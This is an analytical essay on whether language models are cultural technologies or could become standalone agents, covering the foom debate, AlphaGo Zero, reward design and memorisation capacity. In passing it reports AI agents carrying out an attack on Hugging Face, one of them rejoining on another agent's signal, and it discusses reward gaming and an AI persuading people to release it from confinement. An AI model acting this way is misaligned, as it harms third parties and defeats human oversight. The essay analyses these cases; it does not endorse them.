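Farrell and colleagues argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in a relationship with thousands of earlier applicants, along with millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. The relationship runs through a machine, roughly as shopping puts a customer in a relationship with farmers and lorry drivers. In Shalizi's example, a programmer gets an answer that depends on people who used to post on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Given the right access, researchers can trace part of the connection to particular source texts. *Reification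 and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, an article in the magazine Compact, endorses the idea and treats the supposed birth of a machine god as the latest stage in a long history of human relations that run through impersonal systems.

The relationship is limited. The earlier applicants don't know about it, can't reply, can't correct the model if it gets them wrong, and, unlike the farmer, aren't paid.

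Farrell and colleagues connect payment to an old tension between the people who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but each profits when the other is paid less. Digital copying had already shifted the balance towards distributors, as the troubles of local newspapers show. Language models may shift it further, because one system processes nearly all the available writing and a few companies own the systems. Chatbot users may also never learn whose reporting is behind an answer, so they may not know which newspaper to subscribe to.

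Farrell and colleagues expect AI to weaken the people it is used on and the people who supply its data, and to strengthen AI experts and policymakers. They do not think this is inevitable. Print eventually got editors and libel laws, and banking got deposit insurance, but only after people had pushed for them for a long time.

None of this depends on whether a model has a mind. Copyright and payment would be just as contentious if it did.

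### Children, teapots and a machine that lights up

The article's claim about minds rests largely on Gopnik's distinction between imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, and innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. A culture needs innovators to produce knowledge worth copying and imitators to keep each generation from having to start again. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) proposes that language models are extremely good at imitation, and tests experimentally whether they can also innovate.

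In the first, participants chose among three objects. One problem in the innovation test was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot works, because one can trace around its round base. The stove is irrelevant. In the imitation test, participants saw the same objects and said which went best with a compass. The expected answer was the ruler.

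The study tested 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults. The researchers gave five language models the problems as text and ran each one six times to cover every order of the three options. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Participant | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3% | 75.9% |
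| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest OpenAI model scored 9% on the innovation test, far below chance, so it must have favored the wrong answer, as one would expect of a system that relies on which words occur together. The next two OpenAI models, however, scored 59% and 76%. The adults clearly outscored GPT-4, but the children's lead over it is uncertain because the nine-point gap is less than twice its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance.

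Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. The improvement between models is some evidence against this, although GPT-4 had also learned from images and human ratings, and they could not tell what had caused the improvement. It is also debatable whether the task requires innovation in Gopnik's sense. A system could find the answer by combining two facts that appear in text on the internet, that teapots have round bases and that tracing an object gives its outline.

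The second experiment used a toy that nobody could have read about. A "blicket detector" is a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Children as young as four played with it freely, worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to start the machine. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several models, including ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models did not work out the underlying principle.

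The children had chosen their own experiments, while the language models were given only descriptions of them and had to draw conclusions from someone else's evidence. Yiu and colleagues also tested reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by acting, and these struggled too, even after training on all the possible principles.

All these systems date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't infer from their scores how a current model would do. Rerunning the same tests wouldn't settle this, because some models cited the group's earlier blicket papers as the source of their answers. A fair repeat would need new toys and puzzles, and would let the models try things for themselves.

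### What the authors concede about agents

Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine could in principle be an agent that seeks out the truth for itself, since human brains do it. In 2025 they claimed that existing systems were far from this, that language models were a different kind of thing from such an agent, and that making them larger would not change that.

They also say that an agent can perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set itself new goals. Language-model agents now do much of this. An agent repairing a program works in a small world, but it acts there and corrects its mistakes. It didn't choose the task, though, and because its weights stay fixed, it loses what it learned afterwards unless it keeps notes.

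In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood describes AI agents on social media that make plans, decide to remember particular people and write themselves reminders, though they sometimes forget to. He compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form lasting memories. The hero is still plainly an agent, so a lack of lasting memory can't by itself rule out agency.

In 2023, Yiu and colleagues said that reinforcement-learning systems came closer to seeking the truth than language models did, because they act on a world and learn from the results. Developers have since made reinforcement learning on checkable tasks a routine part of training language models. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass their tests learns from the test results as well as from what people wrote.

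Shalizi went further than the joint article in 2025, writing that language models do not reason or plan, and do not even have goals in the way a thermostat does. That may hold for a model that only continues text, but it is hard to defend for a model connected to tools. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts until the two match. An agent that edits a program until all the tests pass does the same with a more complicated target.

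### Storybooks and markets

In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, which first appeared in *The Economist* in October 2026, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) respond to the challenge that agents pose to this view. They reject the idea that these systems only parrot their training text, and compare them to oral poets. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform an epic for hours. The singers rebuilt the poem each time from stock characters, phrases and situations, rather than memorising thousands of lines.

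On this account, a model has learned the stock patterns of the whole written record, including mathematics and programming, and can recombine them as it generates text. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, explains how this text leads to action. Software called a harness carries out the model's commands and reports the results, which the model uses as it continues the text. Agents find new mathematical proofs this way, trying combinations of ideas until a proof-checking program accepts one.

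One of their examples is an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent apparently stopped when it realised what it was taking part in, then rejoined after seeing a message from another agent that read "GO" and gave a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell think the message moved it onto a different storyline, in which the hero gets the signal and acts.

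This explains well why the agent wavered, but it doesn't show that the agent lacked agency. Shalizi and Farrell's own essay mentions Alexander the Great, who modelled himself on Homer's Achilles and conquered much of the known world. Alexander was still an agent, so whether someone is an agent is a separate question from where their behaviour comes from.

Another reply is that people see agents everywhere. We talk about what the market wants, companies can be legal persons, and storytellers have long taught through invented characters such as Anansi and Peter Rabbit. Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* explains this tendency using the anthropologist Scott Atran's work on religion. Human minds evolved to detect predators and other people quickly, so they also find faces in clouds and intentions in the weather. A chatbot's conversational manner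 is therefore weak evidence of a mind. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that breaks into a computer, because the break-in happens whether or not anyone imagines a mind behind it.

Farrell compares language models with markets in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, where he quotes a 2010 essay by Shalizi. Markets and bureaucracies constantly calculate and relentlessly expand into more of life. Shalizi calls this a drive because "agenda" or "purpose" would make it sound too human. Farrell thinks language models belong with these systems. If so, their lack of a purpose is little comfort, since markets have ruined plenty of people without having one. But an AI agent doesn't need anyone to carry out its decisions, whereas a market would stop if people stopped buying and selling.

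### Made of culture, and not an agent

People who hold this view often claim both that models are made of human culture and that they are not agents. The training process provides very strong evidence for the first claim but almost none for the second, because whether something is made of culture doesn't determine whether it is an agent. A library is made of culture and is not an agent, while an educated adult has absorbed many ideas from other people and is an agent. A chess program that learned only by playing itself pursues a win but contains hardly any culture beyond the rules.

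Other researchers have separate reasons for denying that language models are agents. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to the proposal that a language model's appropriate answers are evidence of knowledge, partly because the proposal treats a model as an agent. A weather model can be accurate about rain without knowing that it is raining. Farrell also describes a school of thought, represented by the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, that accepts the first claim and mostly sets the second aside. Weatherby thinks language is a system that produces meaning whatever its speakers intend, so a model can generate real culture without having intentions.

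Whether language models are agents depends largely on what "agent" means. If an agent is anything that selects actions and adjusts them to reach some outcome, language models with tools already qualify. If an agent must also have desires and set its own goals, the question is open, and how developers made the model won't settle it. Only the weaker definition matters for practical questions, such as whether a system could do harm over several days without human help.

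The first claim is still useful on its own. It explains why models contain so much knowledge without having acted in the world, and why they pick up human prejudices along with human skills. It also gives writers whose work was used in training grounds to seek some of the proceeds.

### Better offices, not a higher mind

Heylighen would agree that culture holds more knowledge than any individual, as does the economic historian Brad DeLong. In his introduction to Shalizi's talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, DeLong calls the body of knowledge built up over the past 5,000 years the real superintelligence, and language models a dangerously seductive key to its front door. But Heylighen expects people and computers to integrate into a thinking system with new abilities, whereas Farrell and Shalizi expect another large, impersonal institution that helps some people and harms others, and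 whose blind spots will take years to find.

Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute applies this view to government offices. The branches of the US armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise terms. Language models are very good at translating between jargons, and Farrell and Shalizi expect this to do more good than harm. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and smooth translation could hide them until an operation goes wrong. Models may also connect files from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida that nobody had thought to compare, which would help a government serve its citizens or monitor them.

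Public consultations raise a similar problem. A model can sort a hundred thousand comments into themes in an afternoon, but it is much less likely to notice the one letter about a problem no official has heard of. Finding such problems is often the reason for consulting the public. Another example comes from China, where officials judge provincial administrators by numbers such as economic growth, so the administrators manipulate the numbers. If the officials switch to reports written by a language model, the administrators can start writing documents designed to influence the model.

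Farrell and Shalizi think that talk of superintelligence has already done damage. One of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal bureaucracy, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

Their forecast is deliberately modest. They bet that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. They say they are not testing their account against predictions of AGI, since a detailed description is almost certain to be more accurate than a bold, simplified argument, though often less useful. This makes the account hard to refute, because new uses of AI will always produce some winners, losers and blind spots, whether the systems are modest office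 tools or something far more capable.

Evans's position is less settled. The 2025 article suggested building groups of models with different perspectives that would debate each other, and by 2026 he was writing about an intelligence explosion among people and agents. Evidently, someone can start from the view that models are a cultural technology and still expect something close to the global brain.

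Farrell and Shalizi argue that any AI, even one close to AGI, would lose information. That is probably right, but the same is true of every civil servant, scientist and government department. A machine could have blind spots and still do better than the people it replaced.

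## The view that a model can absorb human knowledge and then stand alone

On the standalone view, a machine can start with what people have written, then try things and learn from the results, which is how people got much of their knowledge. Unlike a book, it could then discover mistakes in what people wrote. No single author sets out the whole case in these terms, but in its strongest form it has four steps.

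1. Text holds a large share of what people know, and training can copy much of it into a model's weights.
2. Anyone who has the weights can duplicate them and run them on any suitable computers.
3. A system that starts with this knowledge can go on learning from its own trials, including things that nobody has written down.
4. Once its own trials teach it more than people can, it no longer needs the people who supplied the knowledge.

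The argument accepts what the other two views say about where models get their knowledge, and disputes only whether the dependence lasts.

Developers can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, in the time it takes to copy a file. A trainee surgeon, by contrast, needs more than a decade to learn what her teachers already know, and when she retires somebody has to start again with the next trainee. Copies can also divide up the work of learning. If a thousand of them each try something different for a day, the developers can train the next version on all thousand results.

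The hardest step to defend is the inference that a system that learns by trial no longer needs people. A system can teach itself only where it can try something and see the result. It might learn a great deal about programming this way but nothing about why two families in a village won't speak to each other. The conclusion therefore needs separate support for each kind of work, and it holds for a whole society only if trials can replace nearly everything that people now contribute.

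### Chalmers and Bostrom on machines that learn

In *The Singularity*, the paper Heylighen was answering, Chalmers (2010) calls a method of making AI "extendible" if its designers can easily improve it to get a more intelligent system. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron is not extendible, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because the designers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

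Language models partly copy people and partly learn for themselves. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote, so getting better at predicting mediocre essays mostly means imitating them more convincingly. But text also includes game records and tables of measurements, and predicting those well takes more knowledge than the person who typed them up needed. Reinforcement learning fits Chalmers's definition better than pretraining does, at least when the reward depends on a result rather than somebody's opinion.

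Chalmers's argument that a slightly superhuman machine would lead to a vastly superhuman one assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% better than the last, ability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers considered diminishing returns, which would produce the levelling off that Heylighen predicted, perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself. He thought people were more likely than diminishing returns to stop the process, either by deciding not to build such machines or by preventing others from doing so.

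Chalmers also allowed that the ability that grows might be narrow. For example, a machine could become extraordinarily good at writing programs without getting any better at making peace.

He advised developers to tell early systems as little as possible about people, because a superintelligence with access to human texts could model human psychology and persuade people to release it from confinement. Developers of language models have done the opposite by training them mainly on human text.

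The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a system which reached roughly human ability before it had read much could then improve very quickly by taking in the internet. Language models instead became capable by reading, so there is no comparable body of unread text left to give them a sudden boost.

Bostrom also described collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects organised so that together they far outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. Heylighen's global brain would be an example if it worked. But the definition doesn't require the members to be people, so ten thousand copies of one model could also qualify if they divided up a research programme.

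### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a 2011 in-person debate. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and matter enormously, but they disagreed about whether it would grow inside one project or across the whole economy.

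Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart came closest to this in real life. Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 to build software that would help his team build better software. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. His team was far ahead of its time, but its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

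He thought the same about minds. In the 2011 debate he imagined a group of people with better brains than ours, living in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has much more accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from evolution. Other animals had been surviving for millions of years longer than humans, and humans overtook them because of how human brains work. He guessed that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of 2011 from superhuman AI.

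*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, went through their predictions and gave Hanson a slight lead overall.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer, in the review's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is typing in facts by hand a promising route to AI? | Yes | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Brain copies, marginally | AI | Yudkowsky |
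| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| What matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Computing power | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without human knowledge? | No | Largely | Unclear |

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* agrees that Hanson's expectation about brain copies has become less likely, because machine learning has progressed much faster than the technology for uploading brains. The entry on computing power is perhaps the most one-sided. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996, but nearly all progress since 2012 has depended on far larger machines.

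Yudkowsky's mistake about sharing helps the standalone view. Developers routinely reuse parts of one network in another, and they can sometimes average the weights of two image generators adapted from the same original and get a sensible mixture. Yudkowsky expected two AI systems to form concepts in what would amount to different languages, so that neither could use the other's. Knowledge inside a machine has turned out to be more portable than either his theory or the surgeon's would suggest.

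The review could not settle the last question. Developers train GPT-4 and similar systems on a large fraction of everything people have written, which suggests that Hanson was right about the importance of accumulated knowledge. But Hanson pictured this knowledge spread across an economy, where no small group could gather it. The builders of Cyc, the database he admired, spent decades entering knowledge by hand. Language-model developers downloaded much of the same material and trained a fairly simple network to predict it. The result contains the knowledge Hanson thought essential, in the kind of single system Yudkowsky expected.

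Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3's simple design and broad abilities went even further in his direction than he had argued. The reviewer searched the debate for the prediction he recalled and couldn't find it stated clearly.

### What happened in Go

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence came from Go, a board game that people have played for thousands of years. Over that time they have built up a large stock of openings, tactics and proverbs.

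Google's AI laboratory DeepMind began from that tradition. Its early AlphaGo programs trained first on thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017) and then improved by playing against themselves. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The next beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. It started with random weights and initially played random moves. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a search program uses these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations, concentrating on promising moves. The search usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess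 because it looks ahead. After the game, the training software adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the search stronger, which provides better moves for the next round of training.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

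That score exaggerates the benefit of doing without human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes were each worth about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, finished 1,446 points above the Lee Sedol version, so design may account for most of the gap. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used some hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and the larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11.

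The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better than the self-taught program at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It mastered ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human players learn about them almost at once.

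In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, where he works, Yudkowsky summarised his old position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought AlphaGo Zero had confirmed it. Hanson called the result a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that a narrow tool could make quick progress without much human knowledge. Earlier, when Yudkowsky cited progress in Go as support for his view, Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that big jumps do happen, but most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps, and most of those come from detailed practice.

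### What carries over from Go

Silver and colleagues listed what they did give AlphaGo Zero. It had the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its meaning. It also had a scoring system that a computer can apply to any position. The researchers chose this system for training because human players stop when they agree about who owns what, and the usual rules don't give a clear score if a game stops earlier.

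A computer can simulate Go perfectly because the game's rules are complete, so it can practice very quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 19 games a second. If each trial took a day, as a simple experiment with bacteria might, running that many one after another would take more than 13,000 years. Ten thousand copies of a model working in parallel could finish in about 16 months, but they would need ten thousand sets of laboratory equipment.

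A clear winner matters just as much. A city's housing policy has no final score, and reasonable people can disagree for decades about whether it worked. Housing policy also has no equivalent of the opponent in self-play, an opponent that is always about as good as the learner, so the lessons get harder at the right speed.

The lesson that does carry over is that a learner can surpass its teachers' examples if it gets feedback on its performance from something other than the teachers. A program's tests can provide this feedback, as can a proof checker, software that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Many tasks fall between these cases and housing policy, with feedback that is slow, noisy or partial. Even StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, was hard enough that DeepMind first trained its program on human games.

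Yudkowsky anticipated the objection in 2017. He conceded that Go is a closed system and invited his opponents to write down what they would have to assume about everything else, namely that the world is full of facts that are hard to learn however fast one thinks, that people gathered these facts over centuries, and that an AI cannot absorb them quickly from people. Language models have shown the last assumption to be false for whatever people wrote down. The others still look sound, since nobody can work out by thought alone which drugs are dangerous together. But a machine that has absorbed the facts people already gathered needs trials only to learn new ones.

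AlphaGo Master may be a better precedent than AlphaGo Zero because, like a language model, it started from human examples and then learned from results. It still beat the best players in the world. The standalone argument requires only that a machine can go beyond human knowledge, even if it starts with what humans know.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known recent statement of the idea, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). The paper divides AI development into three eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaGo Zero taught themselves games but, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge, never moved on to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models became general by imitating people but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and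 Sutton expect the coming era of experience to combine generality with that ability, through agents that learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions.

Silver and Sutton's main argument is that when a person rates an answer by reading it, the model can't learn a strategy that the person fails to recognise as good. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the action. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out, while someone who eats the cake can report that it was dry. Silver and Sutton also point out that an AI trained to reason like the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. Only observation and experiment could have taken it further, and today's human reasoning presumably contains mistakes of its own.

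Their example of the transition is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and AI systems have since solved far harder problems. Mathematics is much broader than Go, but in both a computer can check the result.

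For health or education, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines measurements according to what the user wants. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, an agent might learn from their heart rate, sleep and step count, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually correct how the reward weighs these signals. They argue that a small amount of human data could then support a large amount of independent learning.

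In Silver and Sutton's essay, people still set the goals, say whether a cake tastes good and report when something has gone wrong. Silver and Sutton compare this with a dog, which learns entirely from experience, including experience with people. The essay therefore better supports the claim that machines can stop depending on people as teachers than the claim that they can do without people altogether.

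The measurements can also be gamed, as Farrell and Shalizi found in Chinese provincial government, where administrators manipulate the numbers their superiors judge them by. An agent rewarded for a student's marks in Spanish exams may learn to drill exam tricks and leave the student unable to order lunch in Madrid. Silver and Sutton reply that people can adjust the reward when they notice this, as they do when employees game a target. They offer no guarantee that this will work, and they admit that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in. But they expect slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, to limit the pace of self-improvement.

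According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to pursue this idea at a company he founded, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reported at about a billion dollars. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post from August, accepts the essay's direction and its claim that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge cannot reliably discover anything beyond it.

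Evidence from inside the industry gives more reason for doubt. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, reported that a senior employee at an AI company had thought training on easily checked tasks might make models much better at tasks nobody can easily check. He had since concluded that this was "basically ruled out". The same discussion attributed models' improvement at long, independent computer work to training on that kind of work specifically.

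The standalone argument is stronger if skills transfer between fields, because a model could then practise on mathematics and programming and apply what it learns to medicine or law. Otherwise, somebody has to build suitable practice for each new field and decide what counts as doing well, and for now people still do much of that work.

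## How much of human knowledge a model holds

The standalone argument starts from the claim that text holds a large share of what people know and that training copies much of it into a model's weights. People who call a model distilled human knowledge are making the same claim. Researchers can roughly measure how much is copied, because predicting text well and compressing it are the same task.

### Prediction as compression

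Suppose two people have identical copies of a language model, and one wants to send the other a sentence in as few bits (binary digits) as possible. If the model gives the next word a high probability, the sender needs very few bits for it, because the receiver's copy gives it the same probability. A word with probability p takes −log2(p) bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half, 3 bits at one eighth and about 6.6 bits at one in a hundred. Developers lower this same quantity during pretraining, measured in different units.

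Suppose a message begins "Neil Armstrong", and the model then gives "landed" a probability of 1/16, "on" 1/2, "the" 1/2 and "moon" 1/8. Encoding those four words with the model takes 4 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 9 bits. Without a model, encoding each word as one of about 130,000 tokens would take 17 bits, or 68 in all.

Arithmetic coding gets very close to these code lengths. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a line from 0 to 1. The model in its example gives the first letter, "A", a probability of 0.45, so "A" gets 45% of the line. After "A" it gives "I" a probability of 0.6, so "I" gets 60% of that stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the stretch, and unlikely letters narrow it most. The sender transmits just enough binary digits to pick out a number inside the final stretch. The receiver has a copy of the model and divides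 the line in the same way to recover the letters. The four letters "AIXI" take seven binary digits.

Delétang and colleagues tested compression on a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. The common program gzip shrank it to 32.3% of its original size, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, shrank it to 8.3%. Chinchilla also compressed speech recordings better than FLAC, a format designed for audio, though its developers had trained it on text. But decompressing the text also requires the model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, or about 140 times the size of the original text. Using such a model to save space makes sense only for many terabytes of data.

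Together, the model and the coded message reproduce the original text exactly. Developers keep only the model, so they lose whatever they can't recover from its weights. The weights are a coarse-graining, in Farrell and Shalizi's sense, which raises the question of how much detail they preserve.

### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits of information. To find how much a model had memorised, the researchers took the total information in the strings and subtracted the bits the trained model still needed to encode them. As they added strings, the amount memorised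 rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

They call this a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible weights. Other measurements are lower. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from a similar test on another family of small models.

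*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store 720 gigabytes. A token is roughly four characters of English, so the training text comes to about 132 terabytes, and the model could hold about 0.5% of it word for word. At 0.8 bits per weight, it could hold about 0.1%. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 748 billion weights, counting a large lookup table, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts its training material at 45 trillion tokens of text and images. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 0.2% of that material.

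These percentages overstate the loss, because raw text is mostly predictable. If Chinchilla compressed the whole corpus as much as it did the Wikipedia sample, the corpus would take up about 11 terabytes, and 720 gigabytes would be about 7% of that. The corpus also repeats many facts, such as those about the moon landing, which need to be stored only once.

The share of the world's text that a model can store, measured in bytes, is a poor guide to the share of knowledge it holds, because a model can also save space by learning rules. There are 810 billion ways to multiply one six-digit number by another, and a list of the answers would fill several terabytes, but the method fits on a page. Morris and colleagues saw something similar when they switched from random strings to web text. The models memorised individual passages until they had no room left. With more text than that, they memorised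 less of each passage and got better at predicting passages they had never seen.

The estimate may also be too high. The models in the random-string experiments had at most 20 million weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 80,000 times as many. Nobody has shown that the figure of 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size. A working model must also use some of its capacity for grammar, reasoning and other abilities, which leaves less for facts.

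### Methods survive better than facts

DeepSeek tested three of its models before post-training on school mathematics problems and short factual questions. The models were trained on similar amounts of text but differ greatly in size.

| Model | Weights | School maths (GSM8K) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 90.8% | 30.1% |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion lookup table | 93.0% | 42.3% |
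| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 92.6% | 55.2% |

The largest model is barely better than the smallest at school maths but gets almost twice as many facts right. The smallest model already scores 91% at school maths, so a larger one can beat it by at most nine points, which explains part of the contrast. On a harder set of maths problems, V4-Pro led V4-Flash by seven points, far less than its 25-point lead on facts.

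DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 has more than twice as many weights as V4-Flash but scored slightly lower on the factual questions, so the choice of training text and the training method must matter as well as size.

DeepSeek also measured how many bits per byte its models need to encode the company's internal documents, private code and academic material. V4.1-Flash needed fewer bits than V4-Pro, although it answers far fewer factual questions. Predicting an unfamiliar document evidently depends more on knowing how such documents are usually written than on remembering obscure facts.

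In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) explains why facts are hard to compress. Someone who knows how universities work can guess that a particular one opened between 1500 and 2025, but choosing the right year takes about 9 more bits of information, which reasoning can't supply. Li wrote 1,400 such questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models on them, from 135 million weights to 1.6 trillion. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of correct answers. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar but looser relationship in 28 models. Meta's Llama models did better than their size predicted, and Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models did worse.

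Li's test case is Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o invented names when asked about its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones from a single year, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from several years. But even the largest open models can't reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers have 10 to 50 citations, a group that includes a great many working scientists.

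Lack of space is only part of the explanation. In principle, 720 gigabytes would hold 640 billion founding years at 9 bits each. Yet Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database with only billions of entries, would take about a trillion weights, even if the model read each fact 100 times. Training stores rare facts inefficiently because a detail that appears twice in 33 trillion tokens hardly affects the average penalty.

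### Lost keys

A model may hold a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the text leading up to it, could complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They then asked four questions about each fact without that text, two in the original direction (where did the band Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

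GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without thinking first. The best models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 points lower. Backward questions were also harder, although the models could usually pick the right answer from a list. When models could think before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't state directly.

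Some of this gap comes from the scoring. A model needed only one success out of two to count as having stored a fact, but had to answer all four cold questions correctly to count as knowing it. Wikipedia is also among the texts developers are most likely to include and repeat in training data. Calderon and colleagues' finding therefore fits with Li's: the best models have stored most of the encyclopedia, though they have some trouble recalling it, and they often lack knowledge too obscure for an encyclopedia.

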